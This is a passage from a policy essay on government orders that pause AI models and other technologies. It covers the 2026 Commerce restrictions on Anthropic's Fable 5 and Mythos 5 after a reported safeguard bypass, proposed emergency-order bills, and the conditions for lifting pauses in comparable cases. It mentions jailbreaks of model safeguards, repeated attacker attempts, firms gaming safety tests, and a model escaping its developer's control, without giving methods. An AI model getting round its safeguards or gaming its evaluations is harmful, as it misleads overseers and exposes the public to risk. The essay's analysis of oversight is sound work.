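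These descriptions are compatible, because Lutnick stated a conclusion in the terms of the regulation that gave the department its power but left out the facts that led to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. The regulation also concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Under the *State Farm* test, Commerce would have had to explain why a danger from China and Russia required cutting off a user in Canada. There may have been a good reason, such as how easily people can hide their location online, but Commerce didn't have to put it in writing.

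It was also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, because the user sends questions and gets replies without ever receiving the model itself. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing technology, but concedes that Commerce could point to rivals who copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), sent by members of Congress on 18 June, asked the department to identify its legal authority and the factual basis for its finding, explain its technical evaluation, and say whether it had followed the public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. On 23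 June a legal technology company sued.

### Reasons given through the press

Officials explained the controls, but mostly without giving their names. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, draws on two administration officials and a senior White House official. They said that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had told the White House on 11 June that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another unnamed official, who called the controls "a last resort". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's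 handling of the warning.

David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, made the case under his own name. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious way round the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

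If these accounts are accurate, the administration had a respectable case for acting quickly. The warning came from an Anthropic investor, which had little to gain from a false alarm. The model was already available to the public, and Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find a broad way around its safeguards eventually. Officials also had good reason not to publish the technique. But Anthropic had disclosed by that evening that the dispute was over a bypass, so the government could have said so too without helping an attacker.

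Anthropic replied mainly that the bypass achieved little. The company said the technique had led Fable to identify a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic compared Fable with other models for officials before the order, but the officials still believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

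Anthropic's later testing supported its position. On 30 June it reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement, but said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The comparison matters because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what anyone can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, so they are weaker evidence than a government test would have been.

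The anonymous briefings didn't always agree with other accounts. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an official told Axios on the first evening that another company had broken through the safeguards on Mythos, but later accounts were about Fable. The mention of Mythos may have been a slip, since the two share an underlying model. Axios also reported that the administration had tried to stop Anthropic from releasing the model, while officials told Politico about new doubts that arose soon after the release, though both could be true. A signed statement would have made someone responsible for getting such details right and correcting any errors.

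The emphasis also shifted from foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter to the bypass and the company's attitude in the briefings. In July, Kessler denied that the order had rested on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". These reasons can be consistent, because weak safeguards make a hostile military's access to the model more serious. But if the *Chenery* rule had applied, a court would have judged the order on what Lutnick wrote on 12 June and ignored the reasons officials added later.

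### How the controls ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, that the company could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Reporters again saw the letter, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also said, without elaborating, that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what the company had been required to do. A named Commerce spokesman said only that the department had worked diligently to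 keep America's lead in AI while protecting its security.

On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported.

Anthropic gave the most detailed public account of what had changed. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier does so in over 99 per cent of cases, though how much protection this provides depends on how often an attacker can try again. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards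 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

That last detail, if accurate, is awkward for the department. Kessler had told Congress that CAISI was responsible for assessing models, so the government's own specialists apparently thought well of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. Perhaps they judged the safeguards strong overall but still wanted one gap closed. Or perhaps the order was a mistake, and the new classifier allowed everyone to move on. A short written explanation of the decision to lift the controls could have made clear which was true.

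Other companies also needed that explanation. On the same day as the first step, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) had asked Commerce to say publicly what threat it was addressing, what steps would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. In July, Kessler instead told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models with the government first. Companies therefore have a reason to cooperate, but they still can't work out which faults would get a model withdrawn.

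### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill that would replace such letters with a set procedure. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a very large AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

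The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary would also have to attach a technical assessment that applies them. This condition weakens the requirement, because a Secretary who publishes no methods does not have to provide an assessment. The White House has so far not published its own testing framework.

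Each emergency order would have to:

- name the developer and the models
- describe, with reasonable particularity, what creates the risk
- give its basis, which can be preliminary at first
- set out the restrictions and a timetable for complying
- state the criteria for rescinding it
- describe any corrective action that would remove the danger

This would have given Anthropic in writing much of what it said was missing from the June letter. How much the public would learn depends on the stage that an order has reached:

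| Event | Time limit | What the Secretary must write | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most | The preliminary basis and the contents listed above | The developer, and Congress within 3 days |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days; renewable on a new finding | The full written finding | The developer, Congress within 3 days, and the public |
| Refusal to rescind | Within 14 days of the developer's request | The basis for refusing | The developer |
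| Rescission | Once the criteria are met or the risk has passed | The basis for rescinding | The developer, Congress within 7 days, and the public |
| Lapse | On the dates above | A notice with the basis for the outcome | Congress within 7 days |

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain the urgency in writing. The Secretary couldn't prolong a pause by issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts.

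A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The developer would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer, so the same office would make the finding and judge the objection. A proposal on the defence-policy site War on the Rocks is stricter on this point and would let a restriction continue only with an independently validated finding.

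The bill restores the "arbitrary" or "capricious" test, and with it the *State Farm* standard, but only for final orders. Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge. It would have to set a timetable within ten days, and the order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise. The court couldn't review a provisional order before a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary withdrew a provisional order or let it lapse, no court would consider whether the evidence had justified it.

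The duty to publish has a similar gap. It covers final orders, their renewals and decisions to rescind, but not provisional orders or refusals to rescind. The Secretary may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of material removed and justify removing it. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order. If Commerce had used section 8, Congress would have received the order by 15 June, but the public would have had no right to an official explanation while the order was in force, or afterwards if it had lapsed without being rescinded.

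Some delay can reasonably be defended, since the first evidence may be wrong and publishing it could expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But an agency can label a finding as preliminary, and the bill's redaction rules already cover unfixed weaknesses. The drafters could close most of the gap by requiring the Secretary to publish the existence, scope and general ground of a provisional order within the three days already set for telling Congress.

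Section 8 would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use an export letter for that purpose, but it might still be able to use one for a different stated purpose. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future Secretary might argue that this is a separate ground, so the written finding, the hearing and the deadlines don't apply.

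### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to a different department. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law in the June case. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

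The Kill Switch Act would let officials slow a system down before shutting it off completely. It would also require developers to report incidents, and would preserve forensic records so that investigators could learn what went wrong. Both measures would help with evidence, which Anthropic and the government were still disputing after the June order. But the sponsors' announcement doesn't mention a written finding, a deadline or a duty to publish, which are the main protections in section 8. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's claim to be the exclusive route could conflict with Homeland Security's powers.

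Both bills belong to the Congress that ends in early January 2027. Unless it enacts them before then, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### A halt with no decision to explain

Section 8 can only bind a government that admits it has stopped something. When the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops, its treaties already required it to give reasons for legal acts. But it never declared the moratorium, so there was no legal act to explain. The EU approved no new crop from late 1998 until May 2004. The WTO ruling covers a shorter period because the panel only looked at events up to August 2003, when the WTO set it up.

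In 2006 the panel found undue delay under the SPS Agreement, both in the general halt and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It did not treat the general halt as a health measure, because the halt was a way of handling applications and imposed no safety requirement of its own. The EU therefore never had to support the halt with a risk assessment, but it also couldn't defend it as a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe enough to approve, which was the central question for the public.

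Six member states had also openly banned particular crops that the EU had approved before the halt. These bans gave the panel measures to examine, and the dispute was at least over evidence. The panel ruled against the bans. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops, so the states couldn't claim that the evidence was insufficient.

The EU argued that the science was changing and that caution was justified. The panel accepted that a government can be cautious, but held that it must still reach a decision. The government could approve a product for a limited time, approve it with conditions, or refuse it and promise to reconsider.

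Anthropic received a poor explanation in June 2026, but it knew from the first evening what it had to stop and whom to negotiate with. Within three weeks it had a way to resume. The crop companies dealt with officials who denied that there was a pause, and some of their applications were delayed for years.

### A model statement of reasons

A useful statement can fit on one page. In the example below, the pause, agency, company, model, law and test results are all fictional. The left-hand column is the complete statement, and the right-hand column explains what each part is for.

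| Statement | What it is for |
|---|---|
| On 4 March the Technology Safety Agency suspended public access to Heron 3, an AI model made by Larkfield. Larkfield's staff may keep using it to repair its safeguards. | Sets the scope. The exception keeps the people who can fix the fault at work, whereas the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. |
| We acted under section 12 of the AI Safety Act, which lets us suspend a model that seriously endangers essential services. | Lets a court or legislator check the power, and check that the reasons below match it. |
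| On 27 February a university laboratory told us that users could get round the safeguards and obtain help with attacks on water-treatment plants. | Gives the trigger and the kind of source, without describing the method. |
| Our testers tried the method 200 times. Heron 3 gave usable help in 62 of those attempts. | Shows that the agency checked the report itself, and gives a result that another tester could try to reproduce. |
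| We ran the same test on three rival models. They gave usable help in 0, 1 and 3 attempts out of 200. | Deals in advance with the objection that other models are just as dangerous. Without a gap like this, the agency would have to explain why it singled out one company. |
| An attack could leave a town without safe water, and Heron 3 has 40 million users. We think this risk is too high to leave access open during the repair. | Connects the facts to the decision, as *State Farm* requires. |
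| We considered blocking only questions about water systems. Our testers got round that filter as well. | Explains why a milder measure wouldn't do. The road safety agency lost its case by skipping an obvious alternative. |
| Larkfield disagrees. It points out that an attacker would also need access to a plant's control network. This lowers the risk, but inspectors have found several plants with poorly protected networks. | Gives the company's best argument fairly, with a reply that readers can assess. |
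| We have found no sign that anyone has used the method in a real attack, but we cannot rule it out. | Admits uncertainty early, so that a later discovery doesn't look like concealment. |
| We are withholding the wording of the prompts because it would help attackers. Two outside reviewers have seen it and confirmed our results. | Tells readers that something is missing, why, and who has checked it for them. |
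| We will restore access when the repaired safeguards pass the test that we are publishing with this statement. | Gives the company a fixed target and makes it harder for the agency to move it. |
| This order ends on 18 April unless we publish new findings that justify extending it. | Ends the pause by default after 45 days, so the agency has to do the work of renewing it. |
| Larkfield may request a hearing by 14 March. Anyone whom the order affects may appeal to the Administrative Court. Signed: the Director. | Says how to challenge the decision, and makes a named person answerable for every line above. |

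## Setting the conditions for lifting a pause

The fictional agency that suspended Heron 3 promised to restore access once the repaired safeguards passed a published test. Such conditions, known as release criteria, determine how long a pause lasts and whether outsiders can tell when it should end. Real governments have differed widely in how quickly and how precisely they set them. Italy's privacy regulator published a checklist twelve days after it halted ChatGPT, while the US aviation regulator took almost seventeen months to publish one for the Boeing 737 MAX. English ministers stopped shale gas drilling until they saw "compelling new evidence", which they never defined. California has told the robotaxi company Waymo what it must prove before its cars return to freeways, but not what results it would need to pass.

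### Five kinds of condition

A pause can end when a measurement meets a limit, when a firm installs a safeguard, when someone completes a procedure, when experts are satisfied, or on a fixed date. Most pauses combine several of these conditions. The choice of conditions matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the side that has to prove its case then loses.

| Condition | Example | Who must prove what | If the evidence is unclear |
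|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | A filter fails in under 1 per cent of attempts | The firm must show that it meets the limit; the agency must defend the limit and the test | The pause continues |
| Required safeguard | An age check when users sign up | The firm must show that the safeguard is in place, but not that it works unless the condition includes this | The pause usually ends, because installation is easy to see |
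| Completed procedure | A programme of test flights, or a public consultation | The officials in charge must finish the procedure | The pause ends with the procedure, unless its findings must also be favourable |
| Expert judgement | The regulator's engineers consider the product safe | The firm must persuade the experts | The pause continues |
| Expiry date | An order lapses after 90 days | The agency must justify an extension | The pause ends |

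A threshold is the easiest condition for an outsider to check, and it suits a harm that testers can count. Choosing the number is harder because it means deciding how much harm is acceptable. A required safeguard suits a known fault with a known repair. When nobody yet understands the danger, officials can't sensibly set a threshold or specify a safeguard, so they may have to start with a procedure. But the firm can't speed up that procedure, and an agency that wants a longer pause can get one by working slowly.

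When experts decide whether to lift a pause, they can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but the public has to take their conclusion largely on trust. An expiry date keeps a pause from continuing after officials have lost interest. However, it could also allow a dangerous product to return because an overworked agency missed a deadline.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* explains that officials had heard of a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. They also objected that OpenAI told people too little about what it did with their data.

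OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April and wrote to it over the next two days, offering to cooperate. The Garante then set its terms on 11 April and published them in full, in Italian and English, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban once OpenAI had taken seven measures, which were due by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models
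- show that notice to Italian users before they registered, or when existing users first returned
- let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
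- let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest
- ask every Italian user's age and turn away those who gave an age under 18

After the service returned, OpenAI still had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. Garante Privacy explained all of this to the public in plainer language in a press release, *ChatGPT* (2023).

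These conditions were good in that almost anyone in Italy could check most of them on the website. They were also realistic, because they let OpenAI erase data that might be impossible to correct. But they mostly required safeguards to exist, without setting a standard for how well they worked. For example, a child could get past the age gate by lying about their age.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline, and the Garante said OpenAI had cooperated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023) reproduces a statement in which the regulator acknowledged the company's "steps forward" and said its inquiry would continue. The regulator therefore followed its published terms fairly closely in lifting the ban.

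The Garante had more trouble with the information campaign, which was due after ChatGPT's return. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company had never run the campaign, and ordered a new one lasting six months. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, that it later disappeared from the Garante's website, and that the court annulled it on 18 March 2026.

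The ground for the annulment was jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator in cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before then. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to the Irish regulator.

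The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. It also did not rule on OpenAI's complaint that the Garante had breached the principle that punishable duties must be clearly defined. The conditions of April 2023 were not before the court, so the ruling does not count against them. But it suggests that an agency should require its most important conditions to be met before a product returns. After that, the agency has to rely on fines, which can fail for reasons unrelated to those conditions.

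### Shale gas in England

Companies extract shale gas by fracking, which means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it. This can set off earth tremors. The government halted fracking in 2011 after tremors near an early English well, then allowed it again in 2012. Under the rules that followed, a company had to stop and wait if its pumping caused a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more, which is usually too weak for people to feel.

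The company Cuadrilla broke this limit at its Preston New Road site in Lancashire in August 2019. Power Technology's *UK government imposes moratorium on fracking* reports a tremor of magnitude 1.55 soon after work resumed there and one of 2.9 later that month. It also reports that the government had hinted in August that it might relax the fracking rules. In early November, weeks before a general election, the government imposed a moratorium instead.

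In *Government ends support for fracking*, ministers justified the moratorium by citing the disturbance to residents near Preston New Road and a new scientific analysis. The government evidently did not oppose gas itself, since the business secretary, Leadsom (2019), told Parliament that Britain would still need a great deal of it in 2050. Ministers said the moratorium would last until someone provided "compelling new evidence". The written statement required this evidence to address concerns about predicting and managing tremors, but Drill or Drop's *Fracking moratorium* (2019) pointed out that nobody had defined "compelling new evidence". Ministers didn't say how accurate predictions had to be, what size of tremor they had to cover, or who would judge them.

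The burden of proof lay with the companies, and the pause made it harder to meet. Cuadrilla offered the regulator further data, but the best evidence about tremors in English shale would come from more fracking there, which the moratorium prevented. Researchers could reanalyse old recordings or study wells abroad, though results from abroad might not apply to English rock.

In September 2022, with gas prices very high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium. A new review from the British Geological Survey had found that forecasting tremors was still a scientific challenge, which hardly counts as the compelling new evidence required in 2019. Instead of meeting that condition, ministers replaced it with two respectable arguments: that the country should tolerate more risk and disturbance to secure its own gas, and that more drilling was the way to get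 better data.

About five weeks later, under a new prime minister, the government reinstated the moratorium. Shapps (2022), the new business secretary, told the House of Commons that the government would "revert to a precautionary approach" and be led by evidence on whether the risk to local communities could be managed acceptably. The science can't have changed much in five weeks. Elected ministers are entitled to disagree about how much risk to accept, but if the government had published a limit, each of them would have had to say openly that they were changing it.

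### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. In both crashes, bad readings from one sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The grounding order did not list the repairs required. For more than a year, FAA officials refused to name a date for the aircraft's return and said it would fly again when their own experts were satisfied.

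Officials turned that judgement into specific requirements in August 2020, when they published a draft airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, along with a summary of their review. The public had 45 days to comment. Before carrying passengers again, an airline would have to do the following for each aircraft:

- install new flight-control software that compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act
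- install display software that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree
- add revised emergency procedures to the flight manual
- reroute some of the wiring to the tail
- test the sensors
- make a flight without passengers

The FAA also had procedures to complete before it could lift the grounding. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in the summer of 2020, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the proposed pilot training together in September. On 18 November 2020 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, signed the final directive and rescinded the grounding order. The requirements closely matched the draft. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, and the FAA took back from Boeing the authority to give each newly built MAX its final approval.

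Of the four cases, the Boeing one has the clearest link between the published conditions and the decision to lift the pause. An airline mechanic could check off each condition. However, the FAA treated Boeing's technical submissions as confidential, so outside engineers could read the requirements but not the test data behind them.

The requirements also grew during the pause. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a flight-control computer fault could push the nose down in a way that might be hard to correct in time. Boeing then redesigned the software to use both of the aircraft's computers. The wiring problem emerged later. Boeing had long maintained that pilots needed no simulator training for the MAX, and it reversed that position only in January 2020. If the FAA had finalized its list of requirements in the week of the grounding, it would probably have missed much of this.

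### Waymo on California's freeways

In April 2026, Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. A company committee then restricted freeway driving there, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). In May, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company as expecting to resume "soon".

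Waymo resumed freeway driving in late July, crediting software updates "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo returns to freeways after recall*). The statement gives the purpose of the updates but not the result Waymo considered good enough to resume. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall papers that Waymo's cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt.

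California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, after three cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A spokesman told KQED that the incidents happened despite restrictions and fixes that followed similar ones in May (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

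*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports the DMV's terms for lifting the restriction. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will then review the company's fixes and decide whether freeway driving can safely resume. If faults remain, the restriction stays. The DMV gave no specific threshold for passing the review and, as Potter notes, no timeline.

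These terms are better than the English ones because they name the situations that matter and let Waymo keep gathering evidence. The order covers driverless cars, so Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But "other situations" could mean almost anything, and "safely" does not specify how rare mistakes must be.

At the end of November the restriction was still in force, and Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes. The DMV has good reason to ask for results rather than accept another software update as proof. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are asking whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations came after the company said it had deployed that update.

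### What "under 1 per cent" takes to prove

Suppose the agency in the Heron 3 case sets the condition that the safeguard fails in under 1 per cent of attempts. Testers can't observe the true failure rate. They can only count failures in a sample, and a small sample can make a weak safeguard look better than it is. A safeguard that fails in exactly 1 per cent of attempts would have no failures in 100 trials more than a third of the time.

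The agency therefore needs an upper limit, meaning the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

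The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, testers need 3/*n* = 0.01, which means about 300 trials without a failure (the exact minimum is 299).

Suppose that Larkfield, Heron's maker, reports two failures in 500 trials. The observed failure rate is 0.4 per cent, but a safeguard with a true failure rate of about 1.3 per cent would do at least this well in roughly one test in twenty. The upper limit is therefore near 1.3 per cent, and Heron does not pass. With two failures, Larkfield would have needed 628 trials to pass.

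The table shows how many trials the agency needs for each number of failures it allows. The last two columns give the chance that a safeguard better than the standard would pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

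A safeguard with half the failure rate the rule permits would still fail the short, 299-trial test about four times out of five. Larkfield should therefore want a longer test, and the agency should fix the number of trials in advance so that nobody can end the test when the results happen to favor them.

The best-performing rival model in the agency's own evidence gave no usable help in 200 attempts. By the same arithmetic, the upper limit for its rate of usable help is 1.5 per cent. On that evidence even the rival would not meet the standard for Heron, so the agency would have to test the rival further or explain why Heron faces a stricter rule.

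A pass covers only the kind of attempt that the testers sampled. If they drew 300 prompts at random from English-language attempts to attack water plants by the reported method, the result is weak evidence about other languages, long conversations or methods invented later. The "over 99 per cent" that Anthropic gave when Fable 5 returned has the same limit, since it refers to the technique that prompted the order. The prompts also need to be independent, because 300 light rewordings of one prompt are closer to a single trial than to 300.

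Even a good list of conditions for lifting a pause can be narrow, as the 737 MAX shows. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. None of the 2020 requirements for lifting the MAX's grounding concerned those bolts, so an aircraft could meet them all and still have this defect.

Real attackers also look for a weak spot and keep using it, and they can usually try again after a failure. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting through. An agency worried about persistent attackers should test whole campaigns of attempts, or require the firm to cut off users who keep trying.

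A 1 per cent failure rate might be a sensible limit for a chatbot filter, but it would be far too high for a car. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so failing in 1 per cent of them would mean more than 100 dangerous mistakes every day. Waymo's actual record was far better, but the DMV still judged that there was an imminent hazard. If the May figure still held in the autumn, eleven incidents in 40 days would be about one in 36,000 encounters. That rate combines city streets and freeways, and the rate on freeways alone was presumably higher.

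Proving that a failure is very rare takes many trials. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 encounters, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Aviation engineers generally aim for catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and no test programme could log the three billion accident-free hours needed to prove that. This is partly why the FAA required specific design changes, such as software that compares the aircraft's two sensors, and relied on engineering analysis as well as test flights.

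### How conditions go wrong

The condition "compelling new evidence" failed because nobody could test whether it had been met. A useful check for vagueness is whether a supporter and an opponent of the technology, given the same results, would agree that a condition has or hasn't been met. They could agree about a wiring change on an aircraft or an age gate on a website, but could keep disagreeing about whether evidence is compelling.

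Officials sometimes change a condition during a pause, rightly or wrongly. The FAA added requirements because its pilots had found a new way for the aircraft to fail, and it published the final list for comment before acting on it. English ministers lifted the shale gas moratorium because they had become willing to accept more risk, although the problem cited in 2019 was still unsolved. Either way, an agency should publish the old and new wording side by side and explain the change. It should be especially wary of changing a limit after seeing a firm's results, because a limit chosen to fit the results doesn't test anything.

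When only the firm knows the condition for lifting a pause, the public can't tell whether the decision to lift it was careful or just convenient. Waymo's return in July depended on standards it had set for itself. Anthropic's Mythos 5 came back to some users in June after promises that the Commerce Department didn't specify. Firms have a fair claim to keep some technical details private, but there seems to be less reason to withhold the condition itself, because a competitor learns little from it.

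Firms can also prepare for a test in ways that spoil it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. An AI developer could spoil a test without meaning to. If it trained its filter on the published test prompts, the filter could learn to block those prompts and little else. A firm could also retake the test until it passed. A safeguard that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so a firm that tried twenty times would have nearly a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once.

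To keep firms from preparing only for specific test items, governments should publish the method, the pass mark and the number of trials but keep the items secret until the test is over. An independent tester can draw fresh items for each round and report the results of every round, including failures. Where the condition is a repair, the firm should know exactly what inspectors will look for, because there is no harm in a firm such as Boeing preparing for a wiring inspection by fixing the wiring.

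### Fixed rules and discretion

The best argument for leaving officials some discretion is that they know little when a pause begins. A list of conditions written in March 2019 would have covered MCAS but missed the computer fault that the FAA's pilots found in June, and a regulator bound by that list might have had to release an aircraft it knew to be unsafe. A fixed number also gives a firm a reason to improve the number instead of the product, as charities did with Charity Navigator's score for overheads. And when harm is too rare to measure directly, someone has to weigh simulations, design reviews and limited real-world testing against each other, which no formula does well.

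Fixed rules are most valuable when officials are under pressure. Ministers facing an election or a fuel shortage can persuade themselves that almost any evidence is compelling, or that none is. If they have to set a limit before the results come in, they must state how much risk they will accept before they know whom the results will help. Fixed rules also let a firm decide whether a repair is worth paying for, and courts can enforce them.

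In these cases, discretion worked best when officials used it to add a condition after discovering a new danger, and worst when they used it to decide whether an undefined standard had been met. An agency could therefore publish specific conditions as soon as it understands the fault, and keep the power to add others in writing when new evidence turns up. Once the firm has met the published conditions, the agency should have to lift the pause by a set date or publish its evidence of a danger they didn't cover. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this by requiring each emergency order to state the criteria for rescinding it.

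An agency could abuse the power to add conditions by raising a new objection every month. But it would have to put each objection in writing, with evidence, so that the firm's engineers and a court could challenge it. This leaves the firm much better off than if the pause lasted until an official felt satisfied.

California could still set such conditions for Waymo. The DMV could name the situations that worry it, such as a lane closed with cones, a closed ramp or a police traffic break. It could then require Waymo's cars to encounter these situations a set number of times with a specialist at the wheel, and limit how often the specialist may intervene. It could also promise a decision within thirty days of receiving the results. The DMV's engineers would still have to judge whether staged closures are enough like real ones for the results to count.

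## Announcing a pause and keeping people informed

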